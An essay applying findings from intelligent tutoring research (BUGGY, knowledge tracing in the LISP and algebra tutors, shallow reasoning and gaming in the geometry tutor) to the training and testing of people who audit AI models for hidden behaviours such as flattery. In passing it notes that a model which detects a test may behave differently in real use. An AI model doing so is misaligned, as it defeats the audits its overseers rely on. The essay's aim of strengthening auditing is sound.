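BUGGY's test suggests that an audit tool should require auditors to make predictions before they record a finding. The auditor would write down the suspected behaviour and at least one rival explanation. The tool would then help the auditor find new inputs for which the explanations imply different responses, and the auditor would predict the target model's response to each before seeing it. As in BUGGY, the inputs should include some on which the auditor expects the model to behave normally.

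An auditor might notice that a model praises a weak business plan when the user is an experienced founder who is proud of it. The model may defer to people with credentials, or it may flatter anyone who seems emotionally invested. To distinguish these theories, the auditor should submit the same plan from a hopeful student with no experience and from an experienced investor with no stake in it. A model that defers to credentials should praise the plan only for the investor, while one that flatters invested users should praise it only for the student. Testing more proud, experienced founders would not help, because both theories predict praise for them. The auditor should run each input several times, since one reply may not be typical.

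The auditor can check a prediction by running the model, so this test does not need an answer key. However, it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour on every input, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in use. The method also takes time, so auditors need to choose their inputs well. To encourage trainees to do this, later versions of BUGGY assigned a "cost" to each problem they set.

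The trainees' descriptions also show that someone can predict answers correctly and still describe the error unclearly. An audit team could test whether a written finding is clear by asking a colleague who has not seen the evidence to predict the model's responses from it.

The research on remediation also supports seeking a detailed diagnosis only where it would change the decision. If a company will withhold a model whether or not its flattery comes from deference, the auditor can report the flattery and move on to other risks. If the company plans to fix the model, the cause may matter a great deal, because retraining it on the examples the auditor found may remove the fault from those examples and leave it elsewhere. An auditor should therefore ask what the company might do with a diagnosis before deciding how detailed to make it.

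Both rules are inferences from children's arithmetic and algebra. The prediction rule would be straightforward to test. Organisers could run an auditing game in which half the auditors must pass a prediction test before submitting a finding, then compare the number of true and false findings in each group.

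## The LISP and algebra tutors: estimating mastery and checking it with outside tests

BUGGY's prediction test checked whether trainees understood one pupil. A school, by contrast, has to decide whether a student has learned a skill well enough to move on. An organisation that runs audits similarly has to decide which auditors it can rely on. A few correct answers may be luck, but a long test wastes the time of people who showed early on that they had the skill.

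In the 1980s and 1990s, John Anderson, Albert Corbett and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a way to estimate a student's mastery from a run of answers. They used it in a tutor for the programming language LISP and later in tutors for high-school mathematics. When they compared the estimates with students' results on tests taken without the tutor's help, the estimates were usually too high.

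### Dividing a skill into rules

Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, describe a skill such as programming as a large set of if-then rules that each connect a goal with an action. In LISP, for example, the operator "car" returns the first item of a list. One rule is that if the goal is to get the second item, the programmer should use "car" on the list that remains after removing the first. A student can read this rule in a minute but, according to Anderson's theory, learns it only by using it.

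The tutor had several hundred such rules and checked each step the student typed against them. The first LISP exercise asks for code that returns c from the list (c d e), and the student's first step is to enter "car". An on-screen panel called the skill meter displayed the student model, with a bar for each rule showing the probability that the student knew it. *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* (Corbett, Anderson and colleagues, 1994) reproduces an example in which the bar for the rule for this step rises from 0.50 to 0.80 after the student gets the step right.

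### How knowledge tracing works

These probabilities come from Bayesian knowledge tracing. The method assumes that students either know a rule or do not, and that they never forget a rule they have learned. Each rule has four parameters, which the designers estimate from earlier students' answers. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (L) | The student knows the rule before the first exercise | 0.3 |
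| Learning (T) | A student who does not know the rule learns it at a given step | 0.1 |
| Slip (S) | A student who knows the rule makes a mistake anyway | 0.1 |
| Guess (G) | A student who does not know the rule gets the step right anyway | 0.2 |

A correct answer can come from a student who knew the rule and did not slip, or from one who did not know it and guessed. The tutor works out how likely the first explanation is:

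P(known, given a correct answer) = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

A wrong answer can come from a student who knew the rule and slipped, or from one who did not know it and failed to guess:

P(known, given a wrong answer) = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The tutor then accounts for the chance that the student learned the rule during the step. If P is the result of the first calculation, the new estimate is P + (1 − P)T, which becomes L for the next step.

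Of 100 students, 30 would know the rule, and 27 of them would answer correctly. Of the 70 who do not know it, 14 would guess correctly. Students who know the rule would therefore give 27 of the 41 correct answers, so P is 27/41, or 0.659. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.341, which brings the estimate to 0.693. A second correct answer raises it to 0.919 and a third to 0.983.

Suppose the third answer is wrong instead. The chance that the student knew the rule and slipped is 0.919 × 0.1 = 0.092, and the chance that the student did not know it and did not guess correctly is 0.081 × 0.8 = 0.065. P falls to 0.092/0.157, or 0.587, and the learning step raises it to 0.629. The student now needs two more correct answers to bring P above 0.95.

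The LISP tutor set its mastery threshold at 0.95. In each section of the course, students did a fixed set of exercises and then as many extra ones as they needed to reach the threshold.

### An auditor who answers yes or no

The same arithmetic applies to a person learning to audit. Suppose an organisation wants to know whether an auditor can use a certain tool to detect one kind of hidden behaviour, such as flattery. It prepares a series of practice models, half of which have the behaviour, and asks the auditor whether each one has it. After each answer, it tells the auditor whether they were right.

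An auditor who has learned nothing will be right half the time, so the guess rate is 0.5. With the other values unchanged, the first correct answer raises the estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.35) = 0.435, and the learning step raises it to 0.492. The total increase is less than half what it was with a guess rate of 0.2.

| Correct answers in a row | Estimate with guess rate 0.2 | Estimate with guess rate 0.5 |
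|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.492 |
| 2 | 0.919 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.808 |
| 4 | | 0.895 |
| 5 | | 0.945 |
| 6 | | 0.972 |

The auditor needs six correct answers, whereas three were enough before. Ignoring the learning step, each correct answer multiplies the odds that someone has the skill by (1 − S)/G, where S is the slip rate and G is the guess rate. That factor is 4.5 when the guess rate is 0.2 and 1.8 when it is 0.5.

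Some of the rise in both columns comes from the learning step rather than from evidence of mastery. This step adds to the estimate after every question, on the assumption that practice teaches. That assumption is fair when the auditor finds out the right answer each time. In an exam without feedback, or for an AI agent that keeps no memory of earlier cases, the organisation should set the learning rate to zero. The auditor then needs seven correct answers in a row.

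A question that is harder to answer by guessing would shorten the test. If the auditor must say which of ten equally likely behaviours a model has, the guess rate falls to 0.1 and two correct answers raise the estimate above 0.95. Two cases would still be too few in practice, since both might be easy.

### How well the estimates predicted outside tests

Within the tutor, the estimates worked well. In the 1994 study, Corbett and colleagues paid 20 college students who were new to LISP to work through six sections of the course. At 345 steps in the required exercises, they compared the predicted chance of a correct answer with the actual rate of correct answers. Both averaged 90%, and the predictions identified most of the harder steps.

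The students also took three tests during the course, which used similar exercises and almost the same editor as the tutor but gave no help. To predict a student's chance of completing a whole exercise, the researchers multiplied the chances of getting each step right.

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) reports the same comparison for two later groups, one of 25 students from a study published in 1995 and one of 16 from follow-up work that includes Corbett and Bhatnagar's *Student Modeling in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1997). Each table cell gives the predicted percentage of exercises correct, then the actual percentage.

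| Students | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (1994) | 91, 92 | 87, 76 | 75, 66 |
| 25 (1995) | 94, 88 | 89, 81 | 86, 81 |
| 16 (follow-up) | 97, 98 | 93, 90 | 90, 85 |

Seven of the nine predictions were too high. The errors were not enormous, and the mastery check did help students. In the 1995 study, 56% of students who had to reach the threshold got at least 90% of the test exercises right, compared with 24% of those who did only the required problems. But the tutor still overestimated what students could do alone, even on tests that were about as close to the tutor as a test can be.

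It was also poor at telling students apart. On the second test in the 1994 study, after every student had officially mastered the material, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.31, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 or −1 means perfect prediction. A simple count of each student's errors in the tutor predicted scores better, with a correlation of −0.63.

One cause was that the parameters were initially averages for a whole group. With an average learning rate, a slow learner's estimated mastery reaches 0.95 too early, while a fast learner has to do unnecessary exercises. The 1994 version of the tutor adjusted all four parameters to each student's error rate to correct for this. According to Corbett and colleagues, this improved on the earlier version, which could not distinguish between students at all once they had reached mastery.

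### Why the estimates were too high

The 1994 study considered four explanations for the high predictions. One was that the tutor was already overestimating students by the end of practice, but it was slightly underestimating them. Another was that students stopped trying on the tests, but those who did badly spent longer on them, which suggests they were struggling. A third was that students had forgotten the material, but they did no worse on rules learned earlier than on rules learned recently.

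This left the possibility that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. Corbett and colleagues give the example of a student who learns to use whichever operator is still unchecked on the skill meter. The tutor would count the answer as correct use of the operator, but the student would not know which operator to use on a test without a skill meter. Such shortcuts became easier to find because the tutor stopped setting exercises on mastered rules, which left fewer rules to guess from at each step. The 1994 study therefore recommends continuing to include mastered rules in the exercises, even though this makes practice longer.

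The failure of other explanations was only weak support for this one, but the follow-up studies found more direct evidence. Researchers tested students on facts about LISP, such as what each operator does. The less a student knew, the more the tutor overestimated that student's test score (a correlation of −0.63). When the researchers added these factual scores to the model, its average predictions for the last two tests came within one percentage point of the actual results.

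The best evidence comes from a later experiment in which the tutor gave one group extra feedback about LISP's data structures and operators. Students needed an average of 39.8 problems to reach mastery with the ordinary tutor and 38.7 with the extra feedback, so the two groups looked alike in the tutor's records. On the test that followed, the ordinary-tutor group got 86% right and the extra-feedback group got 96%. Half of the ordinary-tutor group and nine-tenths of the extra-feedback group scored at least 90%.

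The tutor could not detect this difference because its only data on the students came from their work inside it. An audit tool that records how quickly and confidently people use it has the same limitation. If the tool happens to list the feature at fault first in every practice case, auditors will learn to report the first feature on the list and will get excellent scores in the tool.

### The same scores from different amounts of knowledge

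Inferring knowledge from a score raises another problem. In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) describe three versions of knowledge tracing that all have a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05. In the first, 56% of students know the skill at the start and nobody guesses correctly. In the second, 36% know it and the guess rate is 0.30. In the third, only 1% know it and the guess rate is 0.53.

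All three versions predict that about 53% of students will answer the first question correctly. In the first version, this is 0.56 × 0.95. In the third, it comes almost entirely from guessing, since 0.99 × 0.53 is 0.52. The three also predict the same average score as one another on every later question. Yet by Beck and Chang's figures, a student needs 24 practice opportunities to reach 95% under the first version and 32 under the third.

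They concluded that performance data alone could not show which version was right. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) later corrected this in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, proving that the data do determine the parameters under mild conditions. The three versions predict the same average scores but different patterns of answers for individual students. If nobody can guess, a student who gets the first question right must know the skill and has a 95% chance of getting the second right. Under the third version, the same student probably guessed, and the chance is only 58%. A researcher can tell these two versions apart using each student's full record, but not using class averages alone.

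Doroudi and Brunskill say the real problem is that the best-fitting values can contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean. In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (2024), Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro still list this as a fault of a standard fitting method. Values that avoid this contradiction can still be absurd. Beck and Chang fitted the model to data from 360 children who used a reading tutor, and the result implied that a child would need 22,313 encounters with the word "twist" to master it. When they gave the fitting program rough expected values in advance, the number fell to 15. The two models predicted new children's answers almost equally well.

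A model can predict scores fairly well and still be badly wrong about what people know. For an auditor's exam, the safest course is to set the guess rate through the test's design instead of estimating it from results. If each question has ten options and each option is correct equally often, guessing will be right about 10% of the time.

### Where to set the threshold

The 0.95 threshold is a convention. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) asked whether a higher threshold would prepare students better for the next skill. They used records of 543 students from Rori, a mathematics tutor that children in several African countries use through WhatsApp. Each short lesson has ten questions on one skill. Rori did not use a mastery check, so the researchers could calculate each student's mastery estimate at the end of a lesson and see how the student did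 in the next one.

Students got an average of 83% of the next lesson's questions right after finishing a lesson with a mastery estimate of at least 0.98, compared with 69% after finishing with an estimate between 0.95 and 0.98. Controlling for differences between students and between lessons reduced this gap to about four percentage points, which was still statistically significant. Scores did not differ significantly between students just above 0.95 and those just below it.

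Zhang and colleagues recommend considering a threshold of 0.98, but they note that their study cannot show that extra practice caused the better results. Students who reach 0.98 may be more able or more careful in ways the analysis missed. I would be even more cautious about applying the number to auditors, because raising the threshold does not correct an estimate that is too high. The LISP students needed better feedback about the facts more than extra problems of the same kind.

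A threshold also depends on software that applies it correctly. In *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021), Zhang and MacLellan tested a version of knowledge tracing on 30 simulated students who were learning to add and multiply fractions. The program declared mastery of one skill from the fourth attempt onwards, while error rates were still high. This happened because of a mistake in the code. Whenever a student completed one step of a problem, the program updated its estimates for all the skills that type of problem involved. Summer-school workshops had used the code for two years, but nobody noticed the mistake until the researchers ran it with students whose progress they could inspect.

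### The RAND trial

The people who built the LISP tutor also provided the tests used in its studies, but a much larger trial of an algebra tutor used a test from outside the development team. In that trial, John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a commercial course that grew out of the Carnegie Mellon work. Morones (2013), in *Study*, reports that the trial covered more than 17,000 students and 375 teachers at 147 schools in seven states.

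The researchers randomly assigned whole schools to either the new course or their existing algebra course. The new course combined a textbook, teacher training and the tutoring software, which students were supposed to use two days a week. All students took an algebra exam, published by CTB/McGraw-Hill, that had no connection to the tutor's rules or screens. Each school took part for two years, with different students each year.

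IES, the US Department of Education's research institute, paid for the trial and summarises the results in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*. In the first year, scores in the two groups of schools did not differ significantly. In the second year, high schools with the tutor scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Middle schools showed a similar gain, but it was not statistically significant.

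The second-year result is encouraging but not conclusive. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a government review of the high-school trial, gives the trial's design its highest rating but finds neither year's result significant.

It is also unclear how much the mastery check contributed. Sales and Pane (2018) examined the software's records and found that students often left a section without having shown mastery, and did so substantially more often in the second year, when the effect was larger. The gain therefore cannot be attributed simply to students mastering each skill before moving on, although the check may still have helped, since schools were not randomly assigned to follow or ignore it. Teachers may have learned to fit the software into their lessons, for instance. Early exits were also partly by design, because the algebra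 tutors moved students on after a maximum number of problems so that classes could get through the course. Corbett and colleagues report that at one Pittsburgh school, an average of only 18% of students had mastered every skill in a section by that point.

### Tests that match the tutor

An earlier evaluation of the algebra course shows how much the choice of test matters. The course emphasised realistic problems and moving between tables, graphs and equations, while traditional courses focused more on formal calculation. In 1993–94 its developers tested students on both sets of skills. Corbett and colleagues report that students in the course scored twice as high as the comparison students on tests of the skills it emphasised, and 10% higher on standardised tests of traditional algebra.

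Both results are true, and both tests were fair. If a course teaches something new, only a test of the new material can show whether students learned it. But it would be a mistake to read the first number as a measure of how much better the students are at algebra. Anderson and colleagues had noticed the same thing with their earlier tutors, where students could apply what they had learned in a new setting to the extent that they could see how it corresponded to the tutor.

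For an audit tool, the equivalent of an aligned test is a set of target models whose planted behaviours resemble those the developers used while building the tool. A good score on these models shows that the tool can work, but it is much weaker evidence of how the tool performs on behaviours that arose in ordinary training, where some tools do far worse.

### Rules for qualifying auditors

These studies suggest that an organisation should test auditors on cases with known answers, one skill at a time, before it relies on their judgement in cases where the answer is unknown. Someone who can detect flattery may be unable to detect a secret loyalty, so success at one should not count as evidence of skill at the other. The code that Zhang and MacLellan examined mistakenly counted success at one skill as evidence of another. Later cases should include some that test earlier skills, so that auditors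 cannot guess the answer from whichever behaviour they have just studied.

The exam should also use new target models and a different layout from the practice material, with the tool's tips and feedback turned off. If auditors will have the tool in their real work, they should have it in the exam too, and then take a test without it.

Results should include false alarms as well as detections. Suppose ten of the 20 models in an exam have a hidden behaviour. Ana reports it in 18 models, including all ten that have it. Ben reports it in eight and is right about seven. If the organisation counts only detections, Ana does better, with ten to Ben's seven. But if ten of 100 real models had the behaviour, then at the same rates Ana would flag 82 models to find all ten, and Ben would flag 16 to find seven. An organisation that can investigate 82 models may still prefer Ana, because missing the behaviour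 could be serious, but it needs to know both detections and false alarms to decide.

The score should also be corrected for guessing. Ben gave the right answer for 16 of the 20 models. He would have got about ten right by tossing a coin, so his skill accounts for six of the ten answers he could have gained above chance. If 16 of the 20 models had the behaviour, somebody who always said yes would match his score without examining any of them. The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of models with and without the behaviour, and to publish the score that the best uninformed strategy would get. A short exam will also pass some people by luck. If 64 people answered six yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them would get all six right.

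Someone other than the toolmaker should write the exam. The toolmaker can still publish results on its own cases if it labels them as such. An independent trial should also run long enough for any benefit to appear. The algebra course showed no benefit until its second year, so a one-year trial would have missed it. Nobody knows whether auditors need a similar period to get used to a new tool, so a trial should test them more than once.

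### Whether auditing divides into skills

All of this assumes that auditing consists of separate skills that an examiner can list. LISP has a fixed grammar, and a programmer could write down the several hundred rules a beginner needs. It isn't obvious what rules to list for an auditor, who may have to notice that two odd replies have something in common, think of a new explanation, and decide when to give up on it.

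The tutoring researchers also started without a correct list of skills. They treated each list as a hypothesis and used students' errors to revise it. In an algebra lesson about a cannonball, Corbett and colleagues had treated writing the formula for its height as a single rule. If this were right, errors should have fallen steadily with practice, but they fell over the first three problems and jumped at the fourth. The formula had no constant term until the fourth problem, and writing it with a constant term turned out to be a separate skill.

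In the same lesson, each problem asked for the height at two different times. Students did better on the second question than on the first, then got worse again at the start of the next problem. On the second question they could repeat what they had just done, without working out which method to use. When the researchers treated both questions as practice of one skill, they estimated the chance of learning it at each step as 0.44. When they used only the first question in each problem, the estimate was 0.22, so counting repetition as learning had doubled the apparent rate.

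Someone testing auditors could look for the same patterns. If auditors make many more errors when the target model switches from flattering users about their writing to flattering them about their health, "detecting flattery" is probably more than one skill. If auditors do well only when they see two similar models in a row, they may be repeating their last answer.

This method can repair a list of skills, but it cannot show that every part of auditing belongs on such a list. Even with a perfect list, an auditor who had mastered every skill could still fail an audit. Suppose an audit requires five separate skills, each used once, and the auditor's estimated probability of mastery is exactly 0.95 for each. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, the chance of getting any one step right is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.865. The chance of getting all five right is 0.865⁵, or about 48%.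 This calculation leaves out the ability to choose which skill to use.

The objection is a good reason not to license auditors on separate skills alone. They should also have to complete whole audits of models whose faults are already known, including some with no faults. The skill tests would still help to explain why an auditor failed and what to practise next. An organisation could check whether the tests are worth keeping by using their scores to predict who will do well in the whole audits, much as Corbett and colleagues checked their tutor. If a simple count of past mistakes predicts success better, as it did for the LISP students in 1994, the list of skills needs more work.

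## The geometry tutor: right answers for wrong reasons, and hints used as answers

Knowledge tracing treats a correct step as evidence that a student knows the rule behind it. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found a weakness in this assumption while developing the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a high-school course from the same Carnegie Mellon group. Many students seemed to judge angles by eye, giving two angles the same measure if they looked equal in the diagram, whether or not a theorem made them equal.

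A teacher might not notice when a student gets the right answer for the wrong reason. In an invented example, a diagram shows two lines crossed by a third, with one angle marked 70°, and students must find the matching angle at the other crossing. That angle is also 70° if the two lines are parallel. A student who knows the theorem checks that the lines are given as parallel, while one who goes by appearance writes 70° without checking. Both get full marks, and their answers would differ only on a problem in which the lines look parallel but aren't.

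Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, call this shallow reasoning. They add that students were better at finding angles than at naming the theorems they had used. Shallow reasoning could explain that gap, but it may have other causes.

An auditor could take a similar shortcut if all the flattering models in a practice set happened to write long replies.

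### Naming the theorem behind each step

In 2002 Aleven and Koedinger published two experiments on self-explanation, which means explaining a step to oneself to check one's understanding. In the second experiment, one group used the ordinary tutor and the other used a version that had students name the theorem behind each step. They could type the name or choose it from an on-screen glossary of about 25 theorems. This version marked each reason right or wrong, gave hints on request, and kept students on a problem until their reasons were correct.

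Both groups spent the same amount of time with the tutor. Explaining took up much of that time, so the explainers practised finding only half as many angles.

The tests students took before and after using the tutor had three kinds of items. On ordinary items, students had to find an angle, as they did in the tutor. On reason items, they had to name the theorem that justified the answer. The third kind did not give enough information to work out the angle, and the correct response was to say so.

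The groups did equally well on the ordinary items, but the explainers improved more on the other two kinds. The explainers' advantage on the reason items is unsurprising because the other group had never practised naming theorems. The items with missing information are better evidence, because neither group had seen any before and a student who judges by eye will often get them wrong. A school that used only ordinary items would have concluded that naming theorems made no difference.

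Marking students' explanations seems to matter. According to Koedinger and colleagues, when students had to type reasons in their own words and got no feedback, they largely ignored the prompts and wrote very few good explanations. With feedback, they learned to write better explanations and were no worse at solving problems.

Feedback on free text used to require hundreds of handwritten rules, which language models can now replace. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested AI feedback on written explanations with 92 people recruited online to learn calculus for an hour. One group only solved problems. A second also chose a reason for each answer from three options. The third wrote a reason instead, which an AI model marked red, yellow or green with a comment. After two unsuccessful attempts, the program showed a correct explanation.

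| Group | People | Average problems completed | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 29 | 58.9 | 84.6% |
| Reasons from a menu | 35 | 43.8 | 81.3% |
| Written reasons with AI feedback | 28 | 16.9 | 85.2% |

All three groups had started at about 75%, and their final scores did not differ significantly. The test also included problems with missing information, such as deciding whether a function has a derivative at a point when the slope on one side is unknown. On these, the third group's explanations scored significantly higher than the first group's, by 11.9 percentage points. The third group also chose the correct answer more often, but not significantly so. The menu group showed no significant gain on either measure.

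This supports the geometry result only in part. The third group may have become better at writing explanations without reasoning any better. They also received much more feedback than the other groups. An AI model graded the explanations on the test, so an hour of practice at writing for such a grader may by itself have raised their scores. Chen and colleagues also note that in two earlier studies the benefit of self-explanation disappeared when the comparison group used the same time for extra practice.

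### Clicking through to the answer, or never asking

The geometry tutor offered hints in a series that ended with the answer. In 2000, Aleven and Koedinger reported that when students asked for help, they went on to the last hint 82% of the time. LearnLab's project page *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren* cites a later finding that 30% of students' actions were rapid, consecutive requests for help.

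Students also avoided help when they needed it. After several errors in a row on a step, they were more likely to try again than to ask for a hint, and they rarely opened the glossary. In later auditing games, AI agents that audited models also sometimes neglected useful tools.

The tutor's scoring may have encouraged guessing. Its knowledge tracing used only a student's first action on each step, and it penalized a wrong answer no more than a hint request. A lucky guess earned full credit, so a student who didn't know the answer lost nothing by guessing before asking for a hint.

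A few students who clicked straight to the last hint seem to have used the answer as a worked example and then figured out why it was right. In a 2008 analysis of tutor records, which Koedinger and colleagues cite, students who spent a long time on the last hint tended to learn more. A count of clicks would not distinguish these students from those who copied the answer and moved on.

### Gaming the system

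In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) measured how "gaming the system" relates to learning. They defined gaming as getting correct answers and advancing by exploiting regularities in the tutor's feedback and help. For example, a student might enter 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until one is right, or request hints quickly until the answer appears.

Two observers watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in five classes, use a tutor on scatterplots. The observers looked at one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed beforehand, while pretending to watch somebody else. In each of 563 observations, they recorded whether the student was working, gaming the tutor, chatting, inactive or doing something else.

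Gaming made up only about 3% of the observations, but students who gamed more tended to score lower on the final test (a correlation of −0.38). The correlations were weaker for off-task conversation (−0.19, not significant) and inactivity (−0.08). Gaming still predicted lower scores after Baker and colleagues controlled for students' prior knowledge and general achievement.

Weak students may game more, so Baker and colleagues also compared the most frequent gamers with non-gamers who started with equally low scores.

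| Group | Students | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, low first score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The gap between 44% and 68% is large, but with only eight students in one group it was not statistically significant. The classification of students was also rough. Three per cent of 563 observations is about 17 sightings, and 17 students gamed at least once, so the observers must have seen most of them do it only once.

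This correlation does not show that gaming reduced learning. Baker and colleagues suggest that gamers may care more about finishing than about learning, in which case they would learn less even when not gaming. Alternatively, students may game on the steps they find hardest and so miss the practice they most need. Two later studies found no link between gaming and a preference for performance over learning, which counts against the first explanation.

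Later work attributed more of the gaming to the software. Koedinger and colleagues report that over a year of records from a middle-school course, differences between lessons explained 55% of the variation in gaming, compared with 16% for differences between students. Someone who finds auditors skipping evidence should therefore examine the tool's design before blaming the auditors.

### Attempts to change students' habits

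Ryan Baker's group next built Scooter, a cartoon character that looked increasingly displeased when a student gamed the tutor. If a student got an answer by gaming, Scooter set extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. Observers saw 33% of students gaming without Scooter and 18% with it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Overall, the Scooter group learned no more than the group without it.

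The extra exercises may have helped. The third of the class who received the most exercises began behind the others and caught up, while frequent gamers who used the ordinary tutor fell further behind. Scooter's angry expressions were not associated with better learning, and students who received its interventions generally disliked Scooter.

Ido Roll, Aleven and colleagues tried to teach students to use help well. Their Help Tutor ran alongside the geometry tutor and displayed a message when a student rushed, guessed or ignored help. For example, it recommended asking for a hint when a step looked hard for that student. A second trial added lessons on seeking help and exercises in which students rated their ability to apply a theorem before trying it.

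Students used help better in some ways while the Help Tutor was commenting, and gave better answers to questions about when to seek help. But their first action on a new step, before any comment, was no better than the comparison group's. They also used hints no better on a paper test and learned no more geometry. In interviews, many agreed with the advice but did not want it.

Roll and colleagues published a full account of the trials in 2011. In a later review, *Help Helps, but only so Much*, Aleven, Roll and colleagues report that the feedback led students to use help more deliberately, even after the feedback stopped, but did not improve their learning. For auditing tools too, measuring whether people use the tool better is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they have learned.

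### The assistance dilemma

A tutor has to give students enough help that they aren't left guessing, but not so much that they have nothing left to work out. Koedinger and Aleven called this choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. AI chat tutors make it more acute because they can supply a complete answer to almost any school problem.

In an experiment summarised by Koedinger and colleagues, Santosh Mathan and Koedinger varied when a tutor intervened. Temporary office workers learned to write spreadsheet formulas that multiply hours worked by an hourly wage. A common mistake is to write a formula that works in the first row but refers to the wrong cell when copied into the second, where it gives $6,000 instead of $300. One version of the tutor corrected the formula as soon as the learner entered it. The other waited until the learner had copied it and could see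 the wrong result, then helped the learner work out the mistake.

The second group did better, scoring 88% against 79% on an immediate test of similar formulas and 74% against 60% on a delayed test of new kinds of problems. Koedinger and colleagues doubt that waiting would have been enough without the help that followed. They also warn that the method may fail where errors are harder to notice than in a spreadsheet.

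Auditing is such a case, because a wrong theory about a model rarely produces a result as obviously wrong as a $6,000 pay cheque, and an auditor left alone with a mistake may never discover it. Withholding evidence is also harder to justify in an audit than in a lesson, since the purpose of an audit is to find the model's faults, and an auditor who misses one has failed even if they learned something from the search. But an auditor who reads only the tool's conclusion can't catch the tool's errors. A reasonable compromise is to show the auditor everything but control the order in which it appears.

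### Applying this to audit tools

The geometry research suggests four requirements for audit tools and the exams that go with them. Each is an inference from students to auditors.

Exams should include cases in which the right verdict is "not enough evidence". For example, an organiser could train one model to defer to users with credentials and another to flatter users who are emotionally invested in their work. The auditor would have to say which model produced a set of transcripts in which every user has credentials and is emotionally invested. Both models would praise these users, so the auditor could not tell from the transcripts which one it was. Other cases should include a transcript that distinguishes the models, or auditors will learn to choose "not enough evidence" every time. Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of the two kinds.

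The scoring must not reward guessing the way the geometry tutor's did. For a case that has an answer, an exam could give one point for the right verdict, zero for "not enough evidence" and minus three for the wrong verdict. An auditor who is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by committing to a verdict (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3), and only an auditor who is more than 75% sure would gain points on average. In real audits, an auditor who chooses "not enough evidence" should also name the observation that would settle the question, so that this choice leads to a further test.

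The tool should also ask for the reason behind each finding and the observation that supports it, such as a passage in a transcript. These entries need checking, because the geometry students ignored a text box that gave no feedback. The geometry tutor could check a reason against a list of theorems, but no such list exists for audits. A colleague or a program can still check that the passage exists and that it shows what the auditor claims. The calculus experiment is a reason to keep scoring verdicts separately, since explanations can improve without answers clearly improving.

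An auditor should record a judgement before seeing a tool's summary or suspected fault, because such a summary is much like the last hint in a series. Suppose an auditor is right about 12 of 20 models before reading the summaries and 16 afterwards. The record might show that the auditor corrected six wrong judgements and abandoned two right ones. The final score alone would not show the two cases in which the tool did harm.

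The evidence for this third requirement is the weakest. Students in the second Help Tutor trial also had to make a commitment before starting, by rating their own ability, and they learned no more geometry. Early commitment may even backfire if auditors then defend their first opinion. An organisation could test this by randomly assigning auditors to see the summary first or last.

Finally, the tool should log how people use it, including whether they opened the transcripts behind a summary and for how long. The log is useful for finding faults in the tool and for deciding which findings need a second look. It would be a poor way to judge auditors, because those who know that reading time counts can leave a transcript open while they do something else. Baker and colleagues warned of a similar problem with students, where blocking gaming directly could start an arms race in which they find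 new ways to game.

### The cost to experts

These requirements take time. In the calculus experiment, people who wrote explanations spent about three and a half minutes per problem, while those who did not spent about one minute. But the people who wrote explanations learned about as much from fewer problems.

An auditor who reads fewer transcripts may miss a fault that appears only in the unread ones. If a fault appears in 1% of transcripts, an auditor who reads 59 has a 45% chance of seeing it at least once, while one who reads 17 has a 16% chance.

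Slowing experts down may not make them more careful. The first version of the Help Tutor's rules required students to take their time before attempting every step. The researchers dropped this requirement when they found in tutor records that quick actions on steps a student had already mastered were associated with large learning gains.

The tool should therefore ask for reasons and supporting passages when an auditor reports a finding or clears a model, and let the auditor read everything else without interruption. Trainees should explain more of their decisions, because they are there mainly to learn. Qualified auditors could record a first judgement on a random sample of cases, which would be enough to show whether they still notice the tool's mistakes.

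## Classroom and workplace trials in which feeling and learning came apart

Researchers can use a tutoring system's logs to identify students who clicked through its hints, but they have no such record of a student who enjoyed a lecture and learned little from it. That student may honestly report having learned a lot, so researchers have to ask students how much they learned and also test them.

### Lectures that felt more effective than they were

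*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard University, neither of which used a tutoring system. The researchers randomly assigned students either to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class, where students worked in groups and then received feedback from the instructor. Both classes covered the same content with the same handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade students that either was better.

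Students in the active classes learned more but rated their learning lower, though still positively. A physics department that chose between the two methods by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the one that taught them less. The result is a difference between two group averages, so it does not mean that the most confident students within a class had learned the least.

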